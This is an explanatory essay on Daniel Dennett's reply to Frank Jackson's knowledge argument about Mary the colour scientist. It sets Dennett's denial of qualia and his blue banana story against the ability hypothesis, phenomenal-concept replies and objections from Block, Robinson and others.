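# Dennett's reply to the knowledge argument, and how it compares with the ability hypothesis

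## What does the knowledge argument claim, and where can a physicalist resist it?

The knowledge argument is an argument against physicalism (also called materialism), the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Frank Jackson gave the best-known version in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has never seen a colour. One day she sees something red, and it seems that she learns something. If so, there was more to know than the physical facts, and physicalism is false. Daniel Dennett replies that Mary would learn nothing, because someone who knew everything physical would already know what seeing red is like. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that she gains something, but they take it to be a set of abilities rather than a new fact.

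The philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous the phrase "knowing what it is like", which means the knowledge of an experience that people normally get by having it. A chemist who has read about citric acid but never tasted a lemon presumably doesn't know what tasting one is like. This knowledge is supposedly about qualia (singular "quale"), the intrinsic, private qualities that an experience is said to have beyond anything it makes a person do, say or think. Whether qualia exist is part of the dispute. In 1982 Jackson was sure they did and called himself a "qualia freak". He thought a complete physical account of a living brain would leave out the hurtfulness of pains and the itchiness of itches.

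Jackson meant the knowledge argument to count against functionalism as well as physicalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. For them, pain is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to lead to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Neurons can play that role, so functionalism fits well with physicalism, though neither requires the other.

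### Mary and the physical facts

Before Mary, Jackson's paper introduces Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps and can make the same two heaps again after someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded. Fred sees two colours, as different as yellow and blue, where everyone else sees only red. Jackson argued that investigators could find out all about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons then learned to give other people Fred's optical system, people would be eager to find out at last, which would make little sense if the investigators had already known.

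Jackson uses the case of Mary to make the same point about ordinary colours. Mary specialises in the neurophysiology of vision, but she works in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She knows which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Jackson saw no obstacle to her learning all this from a monochrome screen. It seemed "just obvious" to him that she would still learn something when she left the room or was given a colour television.

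Much of the argument depends on what Mary knows before she sees red. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) explicitly counts among the physical facts "everything in completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology", together with all the causal and relational facts that follow, including functional roles. Mary's lessons therefore covered wavelengths and neurons, but also what seeing red leads people to say and how it affects their other mental states. Dennett's reply depends on taking seriously how vast this knowledge is.

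Jackson also tried to head off some misreadings. He claims that Mary does not *know* what it is like to see red, however well she can imagine it. He also claims that after her release she learns something about other people. All the time she was studying them, their experiences of tomatoes had a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. She learns new facts about herself too, but these are no problem for physicalism. Before her release she had no experiences of red to know about, and a physicalist can accept that she has some afterwards.

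The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument* describes a variant by Martine Nida-Rümelin that separates two things that happen to Mary at once. Marianna leaves her monochrome surroundings for a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no view of the sky. She now knows, in a sense, what it is like to see blue. But if someone shows her four coloured slides, she cannot tell which one matches the way the sky looks to other people, and she might well guess the red one. She gains the knowledge about others that Jackson had in mind only when she goes outside.

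The idea behind these stories predates Jackson's work. In 1925, C. D. Broad described a mathematical archangel who could perceive the microscopic structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell. Nagel argued in 1974 that we could know all the objective facts about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Jackson distinguished his argument from Nagel's because bats may simply be too unlike us for us to imagine their experiences, and physicalists make no claims about what humans can imagine.

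### The argument in steps

Jackson's own layout of 1986 was short:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, there is something about other people that she does not know, because she learns it when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical story leaves out.

Jackson held that the argument was valid and its premises highly plausible, and admitted that he could not demonstrate them.

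The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of the argument's conclusion. The weaker is that some *knowledge* about colour vision is not physical knowledge, and the stronger is that some *facts* about colour vision are not physical facts. Only the stronger reading, which Jackson intended, contradicts physicalism, and it does not follow from the weaker. For example, suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he discovers "I am in Amsterdam", he gains new knowledge, but many philosophers would say he already knew the fact itself.

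So a gap in Mary's knowledge does not by itself show that physicalism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies three claims in her story. The *complete-knowledge claim* is that in the room she knows everything physical. The *learning claim* is that she learns something on leaving. The *non-deducibility claim* is that, if both of those hold, nobody could deduce a priori from the complete physical truth what she learns. Deducing something a priori means working it out from given information by reasoning alone, with no further observation, as when we conclude that Socrates is mortal from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". Jackson supported the third claim by arguing that Mary, however good a logician, would not look at her first tomato and remark that she could have worked out what she just learned with a few more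 inferences.

Physicalism may still be true even if facts about experience can't be deduced from physical facts. Water is H2O, but it does not follow a priori from the fact that H2O covers most of the planet that water does. Perhaps experiences of red are related to brain processes in the same way. Jackson answered in 1995 that the example gives only part of the physical story. He argued that the conclusion does follow a priori if we add that H2O is the stuff that fills the lakes, looks clear, has little taste and is called "water". If physicalism is true, he reasoned, facts about experience should likewise follow a priori from the complete physical truth. Many physicalists reject this answer.

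Byrne (2006), in a review of the anthology *There's Something About Mary*, builds this step into a longer version of the argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- **P1.** In her room Mary knows all the physical facts about colour experience.
- **P2.** If physicalism is true, those physical facts imply a priori all the facts about colour experience.
- **P3.** On her release Mary learns something that she was not in a position to know before.
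- **P4.** If she learns something, she learns facts.
- **C.** So physicalism is false.

Byrne thinks a premise is missing even here, because Mary can deduce only what she is able to think. Imagine a logically gifted monkey who knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. It is a theorem that there are also exactly seventeen plane symmetry groups (the kinds of symmetry a repeating flat pattern can have), but the monkey cannot conclude that the two numbers match, because it has no idea what a symmetry group is. Mary may be in the same position. Someone convinced that she learns what red is like will probably also believe that she could not have had the thought beforehand, and physicalism does not guarantee that she could. Byrne considers this flaw fundamental and the disputes about abilities and acquaintance a distraction from it. That seems a fair verdict on Jackson's proof, but it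 leaves open what, if anything, Mary gains, and physicalists disagree about that.

### The ways out

Some physicalists resist the argument by questioning what Mary can learn from lectures. Paul Churchland objected that the argument would also refute dualism, because if a dualist lectured Mary about non-physical qualia over her black-and-white television, she would still learn something on release. Jackson replied that such lectures need not tell her everything about qualia, whereas "you do not need color television to learn physics or functionalist psychology". This reply works only if lectures can convey all the physical facts, and Owen Flanagan denies that a physicalist must accept that they can. He argues that a physicalist has to hold that everything is physical, but can leave open whether the language of the physical sciences can express it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy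 points out that it then becomes hard to say what makes a fact physical.

Dennett accepts that Mary has all the physical facts but rejects P3, the premise that she learns something. Lewis and Nemirow reject P4. Their ability hypothesis holds that knowing what an experience is like is having the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise it, so they can accept that release changes Mary but deny that it adds to the facts she knows. Jackson, who became a physicalist in the late 1990s, came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow.

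Earl Conee also rejects P4, but without appeal to abilities. In a 1994 paper, he argued that acquaintance is a third kind of knowledge, separate from knowing facts and knowing how to do things. Someone can read everything about a city but become acquainted with it only by going there. Similarly, Mary can know all about the quality that experiences of red have, including who has such experiences and when, but become acquainted with it only by having one. For Conee's physicalist, this quality is a physical property. It is hard to say what acquaintance is. If it just means having the experience, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, the reply is trivial, since everyone agrees that Mary has new experiences. If it is a kind of knowledge, gaining it may also involve learning a fact. Brie Gertler adds that a dualist can explain why having an experience is the most direct way to get to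 know its quality, while the physicalist has no explanation.

The most popular reply is that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept, or, as Chalmers puts it in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, "an old fact known in a new way". Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and Michael Tye have all defended versions of this reply. Mary's new concept is a phenomenal concept, which people normally acquire by having the experience it refers to. It refers to a brain property that she already knew under a scientific description, but she could not have reasoned her way from the description to the concept. Loar compares this to a bottle of CH3CH2OH, which must contain alcohol, though nobody could work that out a priori. According to the philosopher David Papineau, supporters agree much less about what phenomenal concepts are, with some likening them to concepts for recognising things and others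 to pointing words such as "this". Critics suspect that any concept able to explain Mary's discovery will reintroduce something non-physical.

In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), Dennett adopts George Graham and Terence Horgan's labels for the main division among these replies. *Thin materialism* is physicalism that denies Mary learns anything on her release, while *thick materialism* is physicalism that grants she learns or gains something and explains it physically. Dennett counts himself among the few thin materialists. Lewis, Nemirow, Conee and Loar are all thick materialists, although they disagree about whether Mary gains any factual knowledge.

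## What is a colour experience, if Dennett is right that there are no qualia?

Dennett can deny that Mary learns anything because he has an unusual view of what there is to know about an experience. He thinks that someone who sees red is in a brain state that picks out a certain property of surfaces and inclines the person to think, feel and act in many ways. On his view, describing that state and all those inclinations describes the whole experience, so there is no further inner redness for Mary's lectures to have missed.

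### What Dennett denies

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, grants that conscious experience is real and that it has properties. If milk tastes one way to you rather than another, that is because of some property of something happening in you. He denies only that any such property is special in the ways philosophers have claimed for qualia. He finds four such claims in the tradition:

- Qualia are *ineffable*: nobody can fully convey one in words.
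- They are *intrinsic*: a quale is what it is regardless of its relations to anything else, including the person's reactions to it.
- They are *private*: no outside test could show whether two people have the same ones.
- They are *directly apprehensible*: each person knows their own immediately, without inference.

Dennett accepts that people see colours, feel pain and enjoy wine. In *Daniel Dennett*, a talk at a symposium in Dennett's honour, Brian Epstein (2025) warns against reading him as saying that nothing hurts or looks red. In *Qualia Disqualified*, chapter 12 of *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett even agrees that there *seem* to be qualia, and tries to explain why.

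In 1988 Dennett declared that there are no qualia, but in 1991 he told Otto, the imaginary critic in *Consciousness Explained*, that qualia "are just those complexes of dispositions". He regards the choice between these two ways of talking as largely tactical. A biologist could likewise call DNA "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force, but this would only cause confusion.

### Where the colours are

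According to a familiar story, physics has shown that light has wavelengths but no colour, so colour must exist only in the eye and brain, not in the world. Dennett points out that eyes and brains are in the world too, and that the only colours in them are ordinary ones, such as the brown of an iris. John Locke said that red objects have the power to produce an idea of red in us. That idea could either be red itself or merely be about red. If it is red, there must be some coloured stuff in the mind, which Dennett mockingly calls "figment".

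Dennett puts colours back in the outside world, as properties of surfaces or of transparent things such as a pink ice cube. He replaces Locke's ideas with *discriminative states*, which are brain states that respond to these properties. They have the content "red" without being red, much as the word "red" can appear in black ink.

Red is hard to identify with any one property of surfaces, because surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different under different lighting. Dennett accepts that no simple property belongs to all red things and nothing else. He explains this with an idea from the philosopher Kathleen Akins, that colours and colour vision evolved together. Flowers evolved to attract insects while the insects' eyes evolved to find flowers, and ripe fruit and the animals that eat it evolved together in a similar way. The animals'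 colour vision came to group together things that were useful for them to treat alike. Once they could tell red berries from green ones, they could also, by coincidence, tell rubies from emeralds.

Colours therefore depend on a class of observers, as tastes do. The chemical phenol-thio-urea tastes bitter to some people and is tasteless to others. If one group died out, the chemical would become simply bitter, or simply tasteless, without itself changing. An emerald that nobody has seen is still green, in the sense that it would look green to normal human observers. Some questions about colour may have no answer. In *Get Real*, a reply to fourteen essays on his work, Dennett (1994) discusses alexandrite, a stone that looks blue-green in sunlight and red by candlelight. He sees no reason to think one of these must be its real colour.

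### A robot that compares two reds

Most people can try to judge from memory whether the red of Santa Claus's suit is deeper than the red of the stripes on the American flag, and it feels like comparing two samples in the mind's eye. Dennett imagines a robot doing the same task. Its memory contains a diagram of the flag, with the stripes labelled "red #163". When someone puts a picture of Santa Claus in front of its camera, its colour system codes the suit as red #172. The robot subtracts 163 from 172 and gets 9, which it interprets as meaning that Santa's red is somewhat deeper and richer.

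The robot never uses anything red to represent red, and Dennett concludes that we don't either. He concedes that the robot's colour system is very poor compared with ours, with few of our associations and built-in biases, but he regards this "vast difference in dispositional complexity" as the only important difference. He expects believers in qualia to insist that the robot has none, and he accepts that, if so, we have none either.

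Someone who believes in qualia can turn this argument around and reply that the robot has no qualia but we obviously do, so there must be another important difference between us and the robot. The example cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that a system can store, recall and compare colours with nothing coloured inside it. Our own ability to do these things is therefore no evidence for inner colours.

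The code numbers are arbitrary. If an engineer multiplied them all by a constant, the robot would compare reds just as well as before. Dennett proposes arbitrary internal details of this kind "instead of qualia". He also considers why numbers seem a poor substitute for colours. Three numbers are enough to identify any colour that people can perceive, but they are not exciting or soothing. He thinks it would not help to add a fourth number for emotion or to translate the numbers back into inner colours. What matters is how the rest of the system uses them. A person who could not use colour as an alarm, as a reminder or to keep track of things would not have our colour vision.

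### The way something looks

Rhesus monkeys prefer blue-green light and become agitated in red light, perhaps because their predators hunt at dusk and dawn. Dennett thinks we have inherited similar biases, to which each of us adds a lifetime of associations. He calls all these tendencies to think, feel and behave in certain ways *reactive dispositions*. The way pink looks to Otto at a given moment is the sum of all the reactive dispositions that seeing pink triggers in him.

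Dennett thinks that qualia only seem to explain our reactions. If we say that snakes make people uneasy because they produce an intrinsic quale of snake-yuckiness that we react to, we say little more than that something about seeing snakes causes the unease. We explain more by saying that our nervous systems have innate biases that release adrenaline, prepare us to fight or run, and bring scenes of danger to mind. Dennett would allow "quale" as a temporary name for the cause until someone discovers the mechanism. Otto rejects this because he means something over and above any mechanism.

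Dennett means the same approach to cover enjoyment. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker asked why, if he drinks fine wine for information about its chemistry, he doesn't just read the label. Dennett answers that we want to be informed about the wine's chemistry "in our favorite way", and that this preference comes from biases in our nervous systems.

His most developed example is of Lutherans in Leipzig hearing Bach's cantatas in 1725. They already knew the hymn tunes behind the cantatas well, whereas we mostly know those tunes from Bach, and we have also heard Mozart and the Beatles. We can't forget what we know, so we can't hear the cantatas as they did. But we could list the differences between their knowledge and dispositions and ours, and learn in whatever detail we liked how their experience differed from ours. Dennett claims that there would then be no mystery left, just an experience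 that we could describe accurately but not enjoy ourselves.

Dennett will say roughly the same about Mary, but the Bach example is easier. Modern listeners know what music sounds like, and can imagine how the Leipzigers felt by thinking of a familiar carol. Mary has never had a colour experience that she could adjust in this way.

### Why nobody can say what pink looks like

Dennett uses a spy trick to explain why we are so bad at describing an experience if it is a physical state that we could in principle describe. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were convicted of spying for the Soviet Union, once needed a way for two people to identify each other, so they tore a cardboard Jell-O box in two and gave each person a piece. If the pieces fitted together, each could trust the other.

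The trick works because the torn edge is so irregular that hardly anyone could copy it. Call the shape of one edge M. The other piece is an M-detector, and practically the only way to describe M is to hold up the detector and say "the shape that fits this". If the Rosenbergs had cut the box with a razor, the edge would have been easy to describe and therefore to forge.

Dennett thinks that Otto is in the same position when he says that pink looks like "*this*". Otto thinks he is pointing at a private quality, but at best he is pointing at his own detector, which detects a public property too complicated for him to describe. On Dennett's account, he can't describe it because there is far too much to mention and we have no access to most of it. Many philosophers had instead thought that qualia are indescribable because they are simple, with no parts to describe.

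Training can give us some access to the parts of an experience that seems simple. When you pluck the low E string of a guitar, the sound may seem to be one indivisible, guitar-like thing. If you then pluck it while lightly touching the string above the octave fret, you hear a higher, purer note. When you pluck the open string again, you can hear that note within the original sound. It was there the first time, and it was part of the pattern by which you recognised a guitar and not a harpsichord.

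So experiences are indescribable in practice, but Dennett sees no reason to think they are indescribable in principle. M has a complete description, although it would be extremely long, and a forger who had it could make a matching piece without seeing the original. Dennett compares Mary to this forger, since she has all the information about her own colour detectors. The comparison has an obvious gap, because the forger needs a new piece of cardboard as well as a description, and Mary may likewise need a new brain state.

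### The taste of beer

Someone who believes in qualia will say that the taste of beer is distinct from our reactions to it. Dennett asks whether people who hated their first sip of beer and now love it came to like the same taste, or whether the taste changed. An experienced drinker may insist that it changed, because they would have loved the first sip straight away if it had tasted the way beer does now. If so, enjoying the taste is part of what makes it the taste it is, which means the taste depends on the drinker's reactions and isn't intrinsic. Peter Mandik, in *Cognitive Approaches to Phenomenal Consciousness*, treats this example as central to Dennett's case against intrinsic qualia.

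Other drinkers will say that beer tastes as it always did and only their attitude has changed. Dennett questions how they could know this, using two invented coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who used to love Maxwell House coffee and no longer do. Chase says it tastes the same as ever but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him now. Either could be wrong. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice, and Sanborn may be misremembering, like an adult surprised by how small a childhood desk is.

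Tests would help a little. If Chase could not recognise the same coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes later, we would have good reason to doubt his comparison across six years. But tests could not separate a small change in taste from a small change in standards, and Chase's own impression is no better as evidence, since it is as fallible as his guess about whether the room has become warmer. So either the taste is separate from all his reactions, and he lacks the direct knowledge of it that people are supposed to have of their qualia, or his reactions are part of the taste, and it isn't intrinsic.

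This is a strong argument against anything with all four traditional features. It has less force against the smaller claim that Chase may be hopeless at comparing today's coffee with the coffee of six years ago but still knows how it tastes now. Dennett replies that if nothing follows from this knowledge, there is little point in claiming it. He quotes Wittgenstein's example of someone who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays a hand on top of his head. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether Chase's knowledge is that empty.

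### Could the look come apart from the reactions?

Otto thinks his qualia could change while all his dispositions stayed the same. Suppose that surgeons secretly switch the nerves from the colour-sensitive cells in his eyes, and he wakes up to red grass and a yellow sky. His reactions have switched too, so green light now makes him edgy. To show that the look of things is independent of the reactions, we have to imagine someone restoring the reactions but leaving the look inverted. A second team could undo the switch farther along the optic nerve, but then the grass would look green again. To restore only his reactions, the team would have to intervene after the colours had appeared in consciousness and before he had reacted to them.

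According to Dennett's *Multiple Drafts* model of consciousness, many parts of the brain interpret sensory input at different times and partly independently, and some of these interpretations influence memory, speech and action. The interpretations never come together in one place as a finished experience for the rest of the brain to react to. Dennett calls that imaginary place the Cartesian Theater. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) adds that the brain compares and combines nerve signals in many ways but never converts them into a further inner medium.

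Dennett finds support in experiments with goggles that turn the visual field upside down. In Innsbruck, Ivo Kohler filmed people who had adapted so well to such goggles that they could ski and cycle through traffic. One could ask whether their view had turned the right way up again or they had become used to seeing everything upside down. According to Dennett, the better people had adapted, the more they dismissed this question as improper or unanswerable. He thinks we should treat questions about inverted colours the same way. A believer in qualia could reply that which way up things look may well be a matter of how we react to them, but that how red looks is not. The experiments don't rule out this reply, but they show that a question about experience can seem to need an answer when it has none.

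### Qualia that do nothing

In 1982 Jackson also concluded that qualia are epiphenomenal. Dennett complains that "epiphenomenal" has two quite different meanings, and that the view seems respectable only because people confuse them.

The biologist Thomas Huxley used the term "epiphenomenon" for a by-product that has no function. A computer's hum is epiphenomenal in this sense, but it still has effects, since a microphone can pick it up. Dennett's dislike of broccoli may well be a useless by-product too, in his case of his brain's wiring. Philosophers usually use the term in a much stronger sense, for an effect that has no effects of its own in the physical world. Qualia that are epiphenomenal in Huxley's sense do not threaten physicalism.

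Qualia that are epiphenomenal in the philosophers' sense could never give anyone a reason to believe in them. If Otto sincerely says he has such qualia, his statement is no evidence that he does, because they have no effect on his brain and he would have said exactly the same without them. Otto might reply that his qualia cause his beliefs, and that these beliefs are not physical either. But then his beliefs cannot affect what he says. If his qualia vanished, he would stop believing in them but still say that he had them.

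Dennett compares such qualia to gremlins. Imagine someone claims that each cylinder of a car engine contains fourteen gremlins, which have no mass, no energy and no effect on how the engine runs. Otto objects that Dennett has just made the gremlins up, whereas people have long believed in qualia. Dennett thinks we should still dismiss the gremlins even if people had believed for generations that they made cars go, and had retreated, as science advanced, to saying that the gremlins are there but do nothing.

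Dennett's argument is a problem for Jackson's own account of Mary. If qualia have no physical effects, the new quale cannot cause Mary to say that she has learned something. One might answer that a single brain state causes both the quale and the belief in it, so the belief is true even though the quale did not produce it. But to know that the two occur together, we would need independent evidence of the quale, and on this view there is none. Still, Dennett's argument applies only to qualia without physical effects, and the knowledge argument's premises do not require that qualia have none. A dualist can hold that qualia do affect the brain, but must then accept that physics leaves out some of the causes of what neurons do.

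### Does the theory leave experience out?

Many readers have felt that Dennett explains everything about consciousness except experience itself. Ned Block's *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* makes this worry precise by distinguishing two things that people call consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, or what it is like to see, hear or be in pain. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is freely available for reasoning and controlling action. Dennett had written that consciousness is "cerebral celebrity", meaning that contents are conscious if they last long enough and have enough influence over memory and behaviour. This looks to Block like a theory of access consciousness.

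Block's main target is Dennett's further claim that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. He finds this obviously false of phenomenal consciousness, since children learn their culture by seeing and hearing, and just as false of access consciousness, since even dogs use what they perceive to guide their actions. He accepts it for some sophisticated ways of thinking about oneself, but considers it banal there. Block also believes that no functional account can capture phenomenal consciousness, though he says his argument does not depend on this.

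Dennett replies that he rejects Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, and that his theory covers both. If an itch can't be conscious without being conscious *to* someone, then phenomenal consciousness already involves some kind of access, and Block has to say which kind. It can hardly be enough that some part of the brain has the information. A snake uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to find it afterwards and touch to locate its head. Even a python holding a mouse in its coils searches for it by smell. Dennett doubts that the snake as a whole has access to the mouse as we would. He suggests that we acquire much of our own integration after birth, with the help of language, so he accepts the claim about culture that Block considers absurd.

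The evidence on colour supports Block's view about culture. He cites Eleanor Rosch's studies of the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour words but remember and represent colours in many respects as we do. But this does little to undermine Dennett's account of colour experience, because reactive dispositions can be innate.

Dennett also challenges people who believe in phenomenal properties. People with blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. Dennett asks believers to imagine a robot with the same pattern, which can use information from one region only when prompted to guess but sees normally everywhere else. If they say that such a robot is impossible, they are making a bold claim about engineering. If they say that it would have phenomenal consciousness, they agree with Dennett. If they say that we could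 not tell, Dennett asks why phenomenal properties should be so important. A believer can answer that what matters about pain is how it feels, whether or not the feeling explains anything else. Dennett admits that he cannot disprove this extra ingredient, any more than he can disprove gremlins. He claims only that nobody has a good reason to believe in it.

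## How could Mary tell that a banana is the wrong colour?

In 1991 Dennett applied this view of experience to Mary by giving her story a new ending. Her captors decide to let her see colours and, as a trick, first show her a bright blue banana. Mary immediately complains that bananas are yellow but this one is blue. When they ask how she knew, she reminds them that she knows everything about the physical causes and effects of colour vision. She had already written down exactly what a yellow object and a blue object would each do to her nervous system, so she knew what thoughts each would give her, and the blue did not surprise her.

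Most people instead imagine that Mary sees a red rose and exclaims that now she knows what red looks like. They also imagine that if her captors gave her two wooden blocks and told her only that one was red and the other blue, she could not tell which was which. Dennett thinks these people have not followed Jackson's instructions.

### From one reaction to all of them

According to Dennett, knowing everything physical about colour vision is too immense to picture, so people instead imagine that Mary knows a lot, perhaps as much as today's scientists. He compares this to imagining that someone is filthy rich to work out what would follow if she owned everything. This would miss the fact that someone who owned everything would have nothing left to buy. Dennett accepts that Mary would learn something in any realistic version of the story, because she would not know everything physical.

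Mary's preparation starts with things she has seen for herself. She knows black, white and the greys by sight, and she can tell how glossy a surface is from how light or dark it is. She also understands the difference between edges where brightness changes, which show up on a black-and-white television, and edges where only the colour changes. From there, Dennett's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

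1. Mary knows every effect that each colour would have on her nervous system.
2. These effects include her own thoughts. Believers in qualia can hardly object to this, since they regard a mere disposition to think something as different from a quale.
3. All she still needs is a way to identify the effects "from the inside", as they happen to her.
4. She can make a start by using any conspicuous reaction that her brain would have to only one colour. If the reaction to yellow is missing, what she is looking at is not yellow.
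5. She knows all the reactions and not just the conspicuous ones, so she can work her way from this foothold to every other colour.

The fourth step is easy to accept. Suppose that red light makes people slightly restless and no other light does. Mary has read about this, so if she becomes restless in front of a coloured patch, she can conclude that it is red. She needs even less to tell that the banana is the wrong colour. She knows from her books that bananas are yellow, so she only has to notice that she is not reacting as she would to yellow.

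The fifth step is harder, because knowing that a reaction occurs is different from noticing it. Mary knows how the cells in her retina respond to blue, but nobody can feel their retinal cells responding. Dennett thinks we have no access to most of what our colour detectors do. Mary can therefore use only the reactions she can notice, and these may be too few to tell one shade from the next.

Her thoughts may also help less than Dennett suggests. Other people think "blue" when they see blue because they have learned to use the word for things that look that way. Mary has not learned this, so she will think "blue" only if she can already tell that the banana is blue. She has to start from reactions that do not depend on knowing which colour she is seeing, such as the inborn biases that Dennett believes we share with monkeys.

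These gaps matter less because Dennett is not trying to prove that Mary learns nothing. He claims only that the usual version of the story does not prove that she learns something. In *Sweet Dreams*, he calls his version and Jackson's "two little fantasies pulling in opposite directions" and says that neither has any authority. He wants people who are sure that Mary learns something to give an argument for it.

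Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, treats Dennett as rejecting the whole thought experiment on grounds of method. This describes Dennett's complaint about intuition pumps well enough. But in the banana story, Dennett keeps Jackson's assumption that Mary knows everything physical, and takes it more literally than most readers do. He denies that she learns anything. Crane considers that denial coherent but implausible, given our normal views about how knowledge depends on experience. He also thinks that physicalists don't need it, since they can say that she comes to know the same things in a new way. Dennett would answer that our normal views come from people who know only a tiny fraction of what Mary knows.

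### Recognising blue and expecting it

Dennett makes two claims about Mary that are easy to confuse. The first is that she could tell, on first seeing blue, that it was blue. The second is that she had worked out exactly what it would be like for her to see red, yellow and blue before she saw any of them. He complains in *Sweet Dreams* that many readers, perhaps most, missed the second claim.

The story directly supports only the claim about recognition. Someone who has never smelled ammonia, and doesn't know how it smells, could still pick it out from a row of harmless liquids if they had read that it makes the eyes water. Mary may have recognised blue in the same way. She also says that the blue did not surprise her, but Dennett simply asserts this, whereas he gives some explanation of how she saw through the trick.

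To infer from Mary's ability to recognise blue that she already knew how it would look, we need Dennett's theory that the way blue looks to her is just the sum of the reactive dispositions it triggers in her. If the theory is right, she had a full description of how blue would look once she had described all those dispositions. Someone who rejects the theory can accept Dennett's account of how Mary detected her captors' trick and still think she learned something when she saw the banana.

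*Destabilizing the knowledge argument and modal argument* (Ross, 2017) quotes a similar response that Chalmers gave in 1996. Chalmers allowed that Mary could perhaps use her knowledge of neurophysiology to recognise a red object, but he thought this would show only that she had some abilities to recognise colours before she first experienced red. He saw this as a problem for Lewis and Nemirow, who think she gains such abilities by having the experience, rather than for Jackson.

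The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that even if Mary could work out how to imagine blue, this ability might be a lucky feature of her brain. To undermine Jackson's argument, Dennett's side would have to show that anyone with complete physical knowledge must be able to imagine blue. Yet most philosophers assume that people can learn physical facts whatever senses they have. A scientist with no visual system could presumably learn everything Mary knows and still be unable to imagine blue.

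Dennett could reply that this scientist knows what seeing blue is like but cannot picture it. He thinks we could similarly know how Bach's first listeners heard the cantatas without hearing them that way ourselves. Jackson also separated knowing from imagining. But many people will find it hard to believe that someone who cannot picture blue knows what it is like to see it.

Another objection is that even if Mary recognises colours on sight, she learns something in doing so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, when Mary sees red and works out that it is red, she forms a new concept of the experience. She then combines this concept with what she already knew to form many new beliefs, such as that roses cause experiences of *this* kind. If these beliefs are new, her earlier knowledge was incomplete. The encyclopedia cites Dale Jacquette's 1995 paper *The Blue Banana Trick*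 for a detailed discussion of Dennett's argument.

Unlike Marianna, Dennett's Mary would know at once which slide matched the way the sky looks to other people. According to this objection, she would still learn everything Marianna learns, but faster.

The objection works against Dennett only if Mary's new concept gives her knowledge that her old descriptions did not. He would say that "this" picks out a state that she had already described completely, together with all its effects. Loar and other defenders of phenomenal concepts would agree, but would still count thinking of the state in this new way as learning. If they are right, Dennett is wrong about Mary, but physicalism could still be true.

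### Does Mary know what her own brain is doing?

Robinson (2016), in *Dennett’s denial of Mary’s ignorance*, argues that Dennett wrongly credits Mary with knowledge of her own current brain state. She can learn from science what happens in a brain when its owner sees blue, but not what is happening in her own brain at that moment. Similarly, a doctor who knows the causes and symptoms of every disease may need a blood test to find out which one she has. Mary could use a brain scanner, but then she would be reading the colour off an instrument, which she could have done in her black-and-white room by pointing a device that measures wavelengths at the banana.

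Howard Robinson had similarly accused Dennett in 1993 of assuming without warrant that Mary knows "every particular physical thing that is going on". Dennett replies in a footnote that his claim does not depend on anything so strong. This seems right for the trick, since Mary needs to know only a few things about her present state, and people often know such things without instruments. We can usually tell that we are restless, or that a certain word has just come to mind. Robinson's objection is stronger against the claim that Mary could identify every shade this way, because she would have to notice far more.

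Mary also needs to know that her brain works like other people's. Jackson's 1986 premise was that she knew everything physical about *other* people, whereas Dennett's Mary relies on facts about her own nervous system. Ross considers a Mary whose colour experiences are inverted, so that she experiences red where most people experience green. She would call green things red. Ross does not see this as a failure, because Mary would be identifying her experience correctly even though she was wrong about the object. But to detect her captors' trick, she has to be right about the colour of the banana. Dennett avoids this problem by assuming that Mary's predictions about herself are correct.

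In 1993 Robinson also accused Dennett of begging the question. He said that knowing what one would say and how one would react is different from knowing what an experience is like, and that Dennett ignored the difference. Dennett answers that nobody has yet explained and defended such a distinction. He thinks it far from clear that Mary would not know what the experience would be like if she knew *everything* about what she would say and how she would react.

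The ammonia example supports Robinson's distinction, since a person can know that ammonia makes the eyes water without knowing how it smells. But that person knows only one or two of their reactions to ammonia, while Mary knows all of hers to blue. Nobody in everyday life has a complete list of their reactions, so anyone who thinks such a list would still leave out the smell needs an argument that doesn't rely on everyday cases.

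In 2016 Robinson added that Dennett cannot consistently appeal to Mary's vast knowledge of physiology while claiming that mental states are only dispositions. If seeing blue is just being disposed to react in certain ways, the details of neurons may seem irrelevant. Dennett could reasonably answer that Mary uses physiology to find out which dispositions she has, including many she has never had a chance to display. An engineer can likewise work out from a circuit diagram how a machine would respond to a signal it has never received.

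Robinson also accuses Dennett of confusing two ways Mary might learn what an experience is like. She might work it out from science alone, or she might put her brain into the state of someone who has had the experience. Only the first would show that the physical facts were enough. The charge does not apply to the banana story, because Mary does nothing to her brain before she sees the banana, but some of Dennett's later variations are more vulnerable to it.

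### An argument that Mary must recognise colours

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. L. Hardin argued in 1992 that Mary's complete physical knowledge would let her recognise colours when she first saw them. Ross thinks she would *have* to recognise them, and that Dennett was too modest when he called his story one fantasy against another.

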